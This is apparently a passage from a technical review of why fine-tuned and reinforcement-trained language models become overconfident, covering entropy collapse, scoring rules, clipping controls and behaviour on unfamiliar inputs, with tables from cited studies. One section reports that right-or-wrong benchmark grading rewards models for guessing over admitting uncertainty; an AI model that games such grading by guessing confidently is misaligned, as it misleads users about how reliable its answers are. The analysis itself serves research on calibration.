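Chen and colleagues also prove two bounds on how confident a model should be in its most probable answer to maximise pass@N. Both bounds fall as N grows. With one attempt, the model should put all its probability on the answer most likely to be right, and with very many attempts it should spread its probability almost evenly over the plausible answers. For example, if one answer is right 70% of the time and the only alternative is right the other 30%, the best probability for the likelier answer is 1 for a single attempt, 0.70 for two and 0.52 for ten. A calibrated model would give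 it 0.70 however many attempts were allowed, so the best model for ten attempts is underconfident. A fall in pass@N is therefore not enough to establish overconfidence.

Direct measurements of confidence give better evidence. Chen and colleagues built an answer to each test problem by taking the most probable token at every step, and recorded the probability that the model gave to the whole answer. These probabilities rose steadily over the four passes, but by the end only a small share of the highly confident answers were correct, so the model was overconfident in the ordinary sense. However, among the model's 16 most probable answers, those with higher probability were still generally more likely to be right.

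Near the end of the first pass, training on the easiest problems made the test result worse and training on the second-easiest no longer helped, although problems of every difficulty level had helped early in the pass. Chen and colleagues found this by calculating, at both points, how a small training step on problems of each level would change a loss based on pass@256. The model was already more confident on easy problems, so training on them probably added confidence without teaching it much. Chen and colleagues' replacement for cross-entropy maximises pass@N directly, which also gives less weight to examples on which the model is already confident.

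They made these calculations with problems the model had not yet trained on, so the harm began before any example was repeated. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a study of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to play games, the variety of the model's moves also collapsed early. This happened within the first few passes, much faster than accuracy improved, both in positions from the training set and in new ones. Some loss of variety is unavoidable when a player chooses good moves more often, but the fall was larger than the gain in accuracy required.

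Chen and colleagues found a much milder effect when they trained the model on worked solutions. Pass@1 rose from 4.3% after one pass to 9.9% after five. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% after three passes and then fell to 60.9%, a change close to the margin of error. Confidence in the most common final answer also rose less. This is probably because each step of a worked solution follows from the previous ones, so the model can learn to predict it. When trained on answers alone, the model has to memorise them, because it can seldom work out the answer to a competition problem in one step. Since current models usually reason before they answer, the large losses in the table probably overstate the effect on them.

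Chen and colleagues also tested the model trained on direct answers out of domain, on AIME24, a set of problems from a harder American competition. Pass@4,000 fell from 80.5% after one pass over the training data to 35.8% after four, more than twice the fall on MATH. This mainly shows that the model's guesses covered fewer numbers, rather than that overconfidence does more damage when inputs shift. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 4,000 attempts about 98% of the time, which is better than the model did even after one pass. The model's pass@1 rose from 0.2% to 1.9%, so its single answers did not become less accurate out of domain.

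### Instruction tuning and unfamiliar languages

Chat models are usually less well calibrated than their base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pairs on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the chat models, although the chat models were 3.7 points more accurate. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, raised ECE to 0.22. But developers normally follow SFT with preference training or reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't show how much SFT contributed.

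In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of SFT by fine-tuning three base models on public instruction datasets in widely used languages. They then tested the models on translations of the same multiple-choice questions. The table gives averages over 42 languages on GlobalMMLU, where each question has four options. It covers ordinary fine-tuning, without the label smoothing they tested as a remedy. The published entropies are presumably in bits, because they exceed log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options. The table converts them to nats.

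| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Entropy (nats) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 32.6% | 1.24 | 0.051 |
| | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 0.66 | 0.317 |
| | Tulu3Mixture | 35.9% | 0.86 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 35.4% | 1.29 | 0.041 |
| | OpenHermes | 37.2% | 1.08 | 0.053 |
| | Tulu3Mixture | 39.1% | 1.02 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.1% | 1.10 | 0.023 |
| | OpenHermes | 43.9% | 0.93 | 0.071 |
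| | Tulu3Mixture | 44.0% | 0.94 | 0.073 |

Entropy fell and ECE rose in all six cases. Huang and colleagues found increasing overconfidence in every language they examined, including those unlikely to appear in the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, which was absent from the data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. These results are clear evidence that SFT can create overconfidence on shifted inputs, as the hypothesis requires. They do not show that the overconfidence causes errors, because accuracy did not fall in Yoruba and rose slightly on average.

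A second benchmark, MMLU-ProX, covers 29 languages and has up to ten options per question. On this benchmark, calibration did not always worsen when entropy fell or improve when it rose. Mistral-7B's entropy fell after fine-tuning, but its ECE improved from 0.150 to 0.132 with one dataset and 0.129 with the other, because its accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points. Llama-3.1-8B's entropy rose, but its ECE worsened slightly.

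Huang and colleagues explain the spread of overconfidence to other languages by citing earlier theoretical work on a network's internal representations of its inputs. That work gives a bound on both error and miscalibration under input shift, which becomes looser as the features in these representations become more dependent on one another. Other studies have found that fine-tuning makes representations less diverse. The explanation is plausible, but Huang and colleagues did not measure the representations in their own models.

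### Polarised probabilities

Fine-tuned models may also stop distinguishing between answers that are likely and unlikely to be right. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, from general knowledge to graduate-level science. They measured a model's confidence in each answer by the probability it gave to that answer's letter. Many instruction-tuned models gave nearly all their probability to one letter on almost every question, which the researchers call polarisation. Models from the French company Mistral were an exception.

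A polarised model may or may not be overconfident, depending on how hard the test is. A model that gives every answer 99% confidence is calibrated on a test where it is right 99% of the time, but overconfident by 49 points on one where it is right half the time. If an input shift makes this model less accurate, its overconfidence rises by one point for every point of accuracy it loses. A study could then find overconfidence and failure together on shifted inputs because the failures caused the overconfidence, rather than the other way round.

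Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their final probabilities were as polarised as those of instruction-tuned models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options at greater length, and their final probabilities were more spread out. They were calibrated about as well as base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers have not published enough detail to test that explanation.

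In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues tested whether confidence over meanings still reflects accuracy in long answers. They collected 685,000 replies from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, with ten samples per prompt, and compared four measures of confidence. When the models stated their confidence as a number, they mostly repeated a few high values. When they judged whether their own answer was true, the probability of "true" was often close to 1. The third measure multiplied confidence over all the tokens of a reply, so it was near zero for any long text. Only agreement between samples, the share that reached the same conclusion, rose reliably with accuracy.

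Müller and colleagues conclude that calibration over meanings persists in complex reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models were often overconfident over meanings and poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. The tasks differed, because Müller and colleagues had models judge each multiple-choice option separately as right or wrong. They may also have used a looser standard of success. They describe their calibration plots as well aligned, but they mainly summarize the results by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. That correlation would be perfect even for a severely overconfident model whose answers with 50%, 70% and 90% confidence were right 30%, 40% and 50% of the time.

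The experiment shows that agreement between samples remains informative after instruction tuning, at least on questions with a definite answer. It included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning changes calibration over meanings. Agreement is misleading when a model makes the same mistake in every sample, though Müller and colleagues found no sign that this was common in their tests.

SFT does not always make confidence a worse guide to quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores on six models before and after fine-tuning for translation, question answering or mathematics. It measured how well each score ranked outputs by quality, not whether confidence matched accuracy. Across the 216 combinations of score, model and task, the ranking got worse in 112 and better in 104. Of the statistically significant changes, 43 were for the worse and 47 for the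 better. Scores based on token probabilities tended to become too high relative to quality, while those based on agreement between outputs tended to become too low. The scores also depended on how closely an output resembled the training data, regardless of its quality, so high confidence after SFT may partly reflect familiarity.

### Why a proper scoring rule does not prevent overconfidence

These results seem to conflict with the theory of cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities minimise its expected value, so training with it should remove overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues predict that cross-entropy training, including SFT, produces calibrated models. However, they tested different training methods on Mistral 7B. Mistral models may not be typical, since they changed less than others in Huang and colleagues' main comparison and were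 the exception in Müller and colleagues' study.

The theory is correct, but its guarantee applies to expected loss on new examples from the same distribution. As with the older image classifiers, once the model has memorised its training examples, a low training loss is a poor guide to its loss on new examples.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, measured how memorisation affects calibration in image classifiers. They trained some networks for 100 passes over 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks, and gave others fresh pictures throughout. All the networks were well calibrated on their own training data. With fresh pictures, ECE on test data stayed at or below about 0.05, even while the networks made many errors. With repeated pictures, test ECE was also low at first, but it rose as the networks memorised the training set, until it was close to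 the test error rate.

A network that has memorised its training set has a confidence near 1 even on new inputs, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by nearly its error rate. In Carrell and colleagues' experiments, the difference between training and test ECE was never larger than the difference between training and test error. If the same holds for language models, SFT should do little harm to calibration when a model performs almost as well on new prompts as on its training prompts. It could do great harm in cases like Chen and colleagues' direct answers, where a model can memorise thousands of solutions and still get more than 90% of new problems wrong.

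A model that has not memorised its fine-tuning data can still be overconfident on test data that differ from them. Suppose a model fine-tuned on English questions answers 95% of them correctly, and 95% of new ones of the same kind, but only 60% of the same questions in Yoruba. If it gave every answer 95% confidence, it would be calibrated in English and overconfident by 35 percentage points in Yoruba. The fine-tuning loss would not penalise this, because the fine-tuning set includes no Yoruba questions. The model would be calibrated in both languages only if it had learned before fine-tuning to be less certain in Yoruba and fine-tuning did not change that.

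Developers could reduce memorisation by stopping training earlier, but this may lower accuracy. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that repeated passes over long worked solutions substantially improved results on other tasks. The gains levelled off only when the model predicted almost every token of its training examples correctly. At that point, the training loss is a poor guide to calibration on new prompts, even though accuracy on them may be at its highest.

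## Reinforcement learning and preference training: entropy collapse

Supervised fine-tuning fits a model to recorded replies. The stages that usually follow train it to produce replies that score well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and a program checks its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, scores the model's replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on such pairs without a scoring network. None of these methods fits the model to the frequencies in a body of text, so their objectives do not require calibration.

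The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gave an early example of calibration getting worse after pretraining. It plotted confidence against accuracy on some of the MMLU questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the version after reinforcement learning. The plots cover one model and one benchmark, and they don't separate the effects of the different steps after pretraining.

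### Why right-or-wrong grading favours certainty

Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The reward rises in a straight line until p = 1, whereas cross-entropy loss is lowest at p = 0.6.

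| Probability of A | Expected reward | Cross-entropy loss (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 points |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 30 points |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | infinite | 0 | 40 points |

Moving from p = 0.6 to p = 1 makes sampled answers 8 percentage points more accurate but makes the model overconfident by 40 points. A user who always takes the calibrated model's most probable answer is already right 60% of the time, so the extra confidence doesn't improve that user's accuracy.

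*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the same incentive in evaluations. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who select models by these scores will favour models that guess, unless the graders deduct points for wrong answers.

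In RLHF, developers usually add a KL penalty that grows as the model departs from a reference copy of itself. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's expected reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, with a reference probability of 0.6 for A and β = 0.1, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to about 11, a probability of 0.92. The penalty keeps the model from becoming certain, but the model is still overconfident by 32 points. Many RLVR runs omit the penalty.

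DPO maximises the likelihood of people's preferences. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that its loss depends only on how much the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected replies has widened relative to the reference model, not on the absolute probability of either reply. If the data record a single verdict for each pair, widening the gap always reduces the loss, much as more confidence in a memorised reply always reduces the loss in supervised fine-tuning.

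### How entropy collapses

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, samples several replies to each prompt. Each reply gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight replies are right, each right reply has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make tokens more probable in replies with positive advantages and less probable in those with negative advantages.

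The effect on entropy depends on whether the tokens that gain were already likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that a small update changes the entropy in a given context by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

where π(a) is the probability of token a, Δz(a) is the change in its logit, and the covariance weights each token by its probability. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, Δz(a) = η π(a) A(a), where η is the learning rate and A(a) is the advantage. If tokens that already had a high probability also have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

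For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.50 nats. If an update raises the likelier token's logit by 0.1 relative to the other's, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × log(0.8/0.2) × 0.1 = 0.022, and entropy falls by 0.022 nats. If the update instead raises the rarer token's relative logit by 0.1, entropy rises by 0.022 nats.

Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. A pretrained model tends to be right more often when it is confident, so rewarding right answers mostly reinforces answers that were already likely. The covariance was largest on the easiest prompts, where this tendency is strongest. A few tokens had far more influence than the rest. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

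The formula assumes that training uses plain gradient descent and can move each logit independently. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves in a run without clipping, which limits the size of updates. But Jin, Gao and colleagues found only a weak correlation in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, where they tested five versions of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They suspect that the difference comes from AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. The covariance is therefore better at explaining why entropy tends to fall than at predicting the size of each fall.

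Jin and colleagues trace the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. When the model samples such a token, the update raises its logit and lowers all the others. Because the model samples likely tokens most often, these updates tend to concentrate the distribution, while updates from negative advantages tend to spread it out. To test this, they trained the model on each kind of token alone. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats with only positive advantages and at 0.88 nats with only negative ones, compared with 0.018 nats in ordinary training.

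### Does better performance use up entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming without any entropy control. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The relation between the two closely fitted a simple curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

In the equation R = −a·exp(H) + b, R is performance on validation problems, H is average token entropy on the training prompts, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Performance reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. With illustrative values of a = 30 and b = 70 percentage points, performance would be 20.5% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 36.8% at 0.1 and 40% at zero, so a model at 0.1 nats could gain only about three more points.

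When fitted to the first 36 steps of training Qwen2.5 models, the curve predicted performance over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve. These results don't establish that models must lose entropy to improve, because any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together will fit a smooth curve. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and data.

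Models can improve without losing entropy. When Jin and colleagues kept entropy close to its level before training, about 0.37 nats, accuracy on the AIME24 problems still rose, finishing slightly above the run in which entropy collapsed. Models can also lose nearly all their entropy without losing their accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a reinforcement learning method called GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test set. The best method in that comparison reached 77.2%.

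### Controls on entropy

Most reinforcement learning algorithms for language models already include clipping as a control. The algorithm may update the weights several times on each batch of sampled replies. Clipping stops a token from contributing to further updates on that batch once its probability has moved more than a set amount, usually 20%, from its value at sampling in the direction of its advantage. A token with a probability of 0.01 at sampling can then contribute to increases only until it reaches 0.012, however good the replies that contain it.

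Raising the upper clipping limit lets rare but successful tokens gain probability faster, which keeps entropy up. Loosening the lower limit lets rare unsuccessful tokens lose probability faster, which reduces entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found both effects in runs that removed one limit at a time. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), entropy fell to 0.03 nats when the researchers lowered a raised upper limit to its usual value.

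The table shows results for several controls that Jin and colleagues tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. Accuracy and pass@64 are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Before training, the model's accuracy was 20.4% and its pass@64 was 68.4%.

| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper limit raised from 20% to 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
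| Lower limit loosened from 20% to 28% | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower limit tightened from 20% to 12% | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Positive advantages reweighted, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

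Final entropy varies about sixtyfold across these runs, but accuracy varies by only 3.5 points and has no clear relation to entropy. Pass@64 is generally higher in the runs that kept more entropy, and the two runs with the least entropy ended slightly below the untrained model. This resembles the loss of pass@N in supervised fine-tuning. The differences are uncertain because two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and solving one more of those problems raises the average pass@64 by 0.7 points.

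The number of updates per batch also affects entropy. With ordinary clipping, final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With the raised upper limit, more updates made entropy rise faster. Extra updates increased rewards on the training problems but added less than one point to average accuracy on the test problems, which suggests some overfitting.

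An entropy bonus adds αH to the objective to reward higher entropy directly. Its weight α is hard to set. Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 stabilised it without improving performance. A KL penalty also stabilised entropy in their runs, but made performance worse. The adaptive bonus in the table instead applies only when entropy is below a target, and its weight grows for as long as entropy stays below it.

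Reweighting positive advantages instead controls entropy through the ordinary reward. Jin and colleagues multiplied the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. They lowered the weight by 0.05 after each step in which entropy was below 0.2 nats and raised it by the same amount otherwise. The method kept entropy near its target and had the highest accuracy in the table, but the margin was too small to distinguish it from the others.

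Cui and colleagues designed two controls that act on the few tokens with very high covariance. Clip-Cov excludes a random selection of them from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. The better of the two raised average scores on seven benchmarks from 38.6% with ordinary GRPO to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. Selecting tokens by covariance may not be needed for the gain in accuracy. Jin and colleagues removed the same share of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages, and got almost the same accuracy as with Clip-Cov (44.9% against 45.0%), although entropy fell further than with Clip-Cov, to 0.058 nats.

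Clip-Cov has had mixed results in longer runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report on training an AI agent, describes a run in which Clip-Cov kept the decline in entropy slow, from about 0.73 to 0.64. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov saw its MATH500 score fall from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The model's replies grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because almost every reply failed, most updates contained no difference in reward for the model to learn from.

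Less varied training data also lower entropy. Jin and colleagues trained the same model on subsets of their roughly 17,000 problems, choosing some subsets at random and others from clusters of similar problems. With one update per batch, final entropy was 0.118 nats after training on the full set (44.1% accuracy), 0.029 on 616 random problems (41.2%) and 0.024 on 616 clustered ones (45.1%). The run with the lowest entropy was the most accurate of the three. The size of the set mattered more than clustering, whose effect was not consistent across sizes.

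Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that many policy-gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy, and that numerical precision affects how fast it falls. They give a different reason to preserve entropy, which is that models trained with their entropy-preserving methods remained easier to train further in new environments. This doesn't imply that the models make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar inputs without that further training.

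### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Jin and colleagues also measured the average log-probability per token that each model gave to right and wrong replies. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave right replies higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. Adding an entropy penalty (an entropy bonus with a negative weight) made both changes larger, while a positive bonus made them smaller, and the larger of two positive bonuses had the stronger effect. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap.

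This experiment supports the second link of the hypothesis better than a comparison of finished models could, because Jin and colleagues deliberately changed the pressure on entropy. But part of the result is true almost by definition. The average of −log p over a model's own replies estimates its entropy, so the replies must become more probable on average when entropy falls. Some of the rise in confidence was also justified, since accuracy more than doubled during training. Jin and colleagues did not report an ECE, which would show how far confidence exceeded accuracy.

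The narrower gap is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a change of scale alone can produce it. If right replies have an average log-probability of −0.4 per token and wrong ones −0.6, and training divides every value by ten, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02. The replies keep the same order, so confidence separates right from wrong as well as before. An AUROC would show whether confidence had become worse at ranking right replies above wrong ones.

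Xie and colleagues measured ECE and AUROC. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO, using the same data from seven benchmark tasks. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they defined confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

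| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues found that ECE improved after all three training methods and that only DPO lowered AUROC. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that reinforcement learning and DPO make confidence less reliable. They attribute the lower ECE after GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting the confidence itself. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that more of it did not fix calibration, but not that it caused the poor calibration.

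The good result for supervised fine-tuning also needs qualifying, because the training data included the questions about whether an answer was correct. The model therefore practised the judgement that the test measured, on the same tasks. Huang and colleagues' models became overconfident after supervised fine-tuning, but they had no such practice and had to answer questions in other languages.

The original model's probabilities were polarised, like those of many instruction-tuned models. Xie and colleagues had the system look up documents when the model's confidence on a trivia question fell below a threshold. It did so for 25.0% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 30.6% at a threshold of 0.9. Confidence was therefore between 0.1 and 0.9 for about 6% of answers and above 0.9 for about 69%, although the model was right only 54% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, about 82% of answers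 fell between the two thresholds.

### Fewer likely continuations

Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, measured how much alignment narrows ordinary replies. Their measure, the branching factor, is exp(H), where H is the average entropy per token. It is the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same entropy. They compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with versions aligned through instruction tuning and RLHF, on tasks that included exam questions, news and stories.

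Alignment sharply reduced the branching factor, for example from about 12 to 1.2 in Llama-3-70B (entropies of 2.5 and 0.18 nats). It had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt. The aligned models had received both RLHF and instruction tuning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

Yang and Holtzman also found that, in most cases, the branching factor fell as a reply grew longer, even for base models. Cao and colleagues instead found that the entropy of base models rose during long generations. Differences in sampling probably explain much of the disagreement. Yang and Holtzman sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.9, which excludes many of the unlikely tokens that can send a long text off course.

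Lower output entropy made accuracy less sensitive to sampling, because random sampling seldom replaced the most likely token with a worse one. On science and mathematics questions, the base model Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% at a temperature of 0.6 with unlikely tokens excluded, but 63.5% at a temperature of 1 with every token allowed. The aligned version's score fell only from 78.5% to 75.9% with the same change.

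Yang and Holtzman suggest that alignment mostly steers a model towards narrow continuations already present in the base model. To test this, they had the base Llama-3-70B write replies, but let a small aligned model supply a word wherever the base model was very uncertain. The small model supplied most of its words early in the reply, and the branching factor then fell faster than when the base model continued its own text. The result fits their suggestion, although replacing words at the most uncertain points may explain some of the fall.

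They also made a reasoning model use a token other than its preferred one partway through its answers, then let it continue. Accuracy dropped sharply, especially late in the answer, where the branching factor was lower. A model with a narrow distribution may recover poorly from such a change, but the forced tokens may also have been mistakes. When one token has nearly all the probability, the alternatives are often errors, such as a wrong digit in a calculation, and a wrong digit would harm the answer whatever the model's entropy.

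## What entropy does when the input changes

The average entropy of a model's replies does not show how entropy varies between inputs. A model could have low entropy on familiar inputs and high entropy on unfamiliar ones. Its low average would then do little harm, because users could treat a rise in entropy as a sign to check the reply. The hypothesis about fragile models can be true only if entropy does not rise in this way on shifted inputs.

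### A model's own text and other text

Entropy rises on some kinds of unfamiliar text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of language models' next-token distributions at each position in various texts. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to a choice among about six equally likely tokens, while at 0.02 nats one token has nearly all the probability. However, the two kinds of text differed in subject as well as author, and the web text had no chat template.

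In a second experiment, five instruction-tuned models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes, in the same format. Each model then processed all five sets of answers, and every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had nearly the same entropy on the Instruct model's answers as on the other models', so the Instruct model's answers were not simply easier to predict.

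G. and Lindsey put the overall difference at three to four times, but it was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. They also followed OLMo 3 32B through training. The base model showed no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own answers only when they appeared in the assistant's turn of a conversation. DPO extended the difference to the user's turn and to text without chat formatting, and reinforcement learning widened it.

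Training therefore lowers entropy most when a model is writing its own reply, which is also where researchers usually measure it. But a reply to an unfamiliar question is still the model's own text in the assistant's turn. The experiment shows that entropy rises on text the model would not have written. Because all 20 questions were ordinary, it doesn't show whether entropy also rises on questions the model can't answer.

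### How surprising tokens raise entropy

Part of the rise in entropy comes from a reaction to improbable tokens. The surprise S of a token is its log loss, −log p. When a model samples its own text at a temperature of 1, the surprise equals the entropy on average, but on other text it can exceed the entropy.

To measure the reaction, G. and Lindsey took a fixed passage, added one token that the model considered more or less likely, and recorded how entropy changed from H to H′. The results roughly followed a straight line:

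(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar for chats and web text. The intercept β was near zero on web text for both the base and instruction-tuned models, but strongly negative in chats. Suppose, for example, that a is 0.2, that β is −0.3 in chats and zero elsewhere, and that entropy starts at 0.5 nats. A token with the expected surprise of 0.5 nats leaves entropy unchanged on web text but lowers it to 0.35 nats in a chat. A token with a surprise of 1.5 nats, meaning the model gave it a probability of 0.22, raises entropy to 0.70 nats on web text but only to 0.55 in a chat. So a surprising token raises entropy in both settings, but in chats a general tendency for entropy to fall offsets part of the increase. The chat measurements come from the start of the reply, and β may differ later.

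A model's internal signal of surprise appears to cause changes in its output entropy. G. and Lindsey found patterns in the network's activations that track how surprising the latest token is. Shifting the activations towards the high-surprise pattern raised output entropy, and shifting them towards the low-surprise pattern reduced it. Other patterns track entropy itself, but shifting the activations along those had almost no effect. How the surprise signal changes the output is still unknown.

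Differences in sampling may explain why Cao and colleagues got the opposite result from Yang and Holtzman for long generations. When the base model Llama-3.1-70B continued a web page at a temperature of 1, its entropy stayed roughly level. At lower temperatures, it wrote mostly high-probability tokens, and its entropy fell as the text went on.

A rise in entropy does not always mean that the model has made a mistake. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, but wrote the first words of the reply themselves, for example "Haggis is". Entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the request named haggis, and the same happened in all eight subjects they tried. Haggis is a good answer to the open-ended request, but the model usually settles on a topic before it writes the first word, and entropy rose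 because the reply departed from that topic. In the base model, which settles on a topic much less firmly, the effect was reversed.

Surprising tokens raise entropy, so entropy should give some warning when an input is misspelt or oddly worded. It may give none when the input reads normally but lacks a necessary fact or contains a false one.

### Inputs with missing information

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted whole classes of words from tests of natural language inference. Each item has two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis. In MNLI and ANLI, the model must judge whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In RTE, it judges only whether the premise implies the hypothesis. Earlier work had found that people have trouble judging many of the items without such words. The table shows the share of items that received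 a model's most common answer before and after all nouns were deleted.

| Model | MNLI, original | MNLI, no nouns | RTE, original | RTE, no nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 63% | 96% | 64% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 87% | 59% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 57% | 51% | 90% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 38% | 44% | 60% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 35% | 47% | 62% | 60% |

Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to almost every damaged item, including 97% of those in the first round of ANLI. The two OLMo models changed much less, so not all language models behave this way.

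The shares describe how much the answers varied across items, not the entropy on a single item. A model that gives "neither" a probability of 0.4 and the other two answers 0.3 each will choose "neither" every time, yet its entropy on each item is 1.09 nats, almost the maximum for three options. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not report entropy for each item, so their result shows that a model's answers can stop depending on the input, but not that its entropy is low when this happens.

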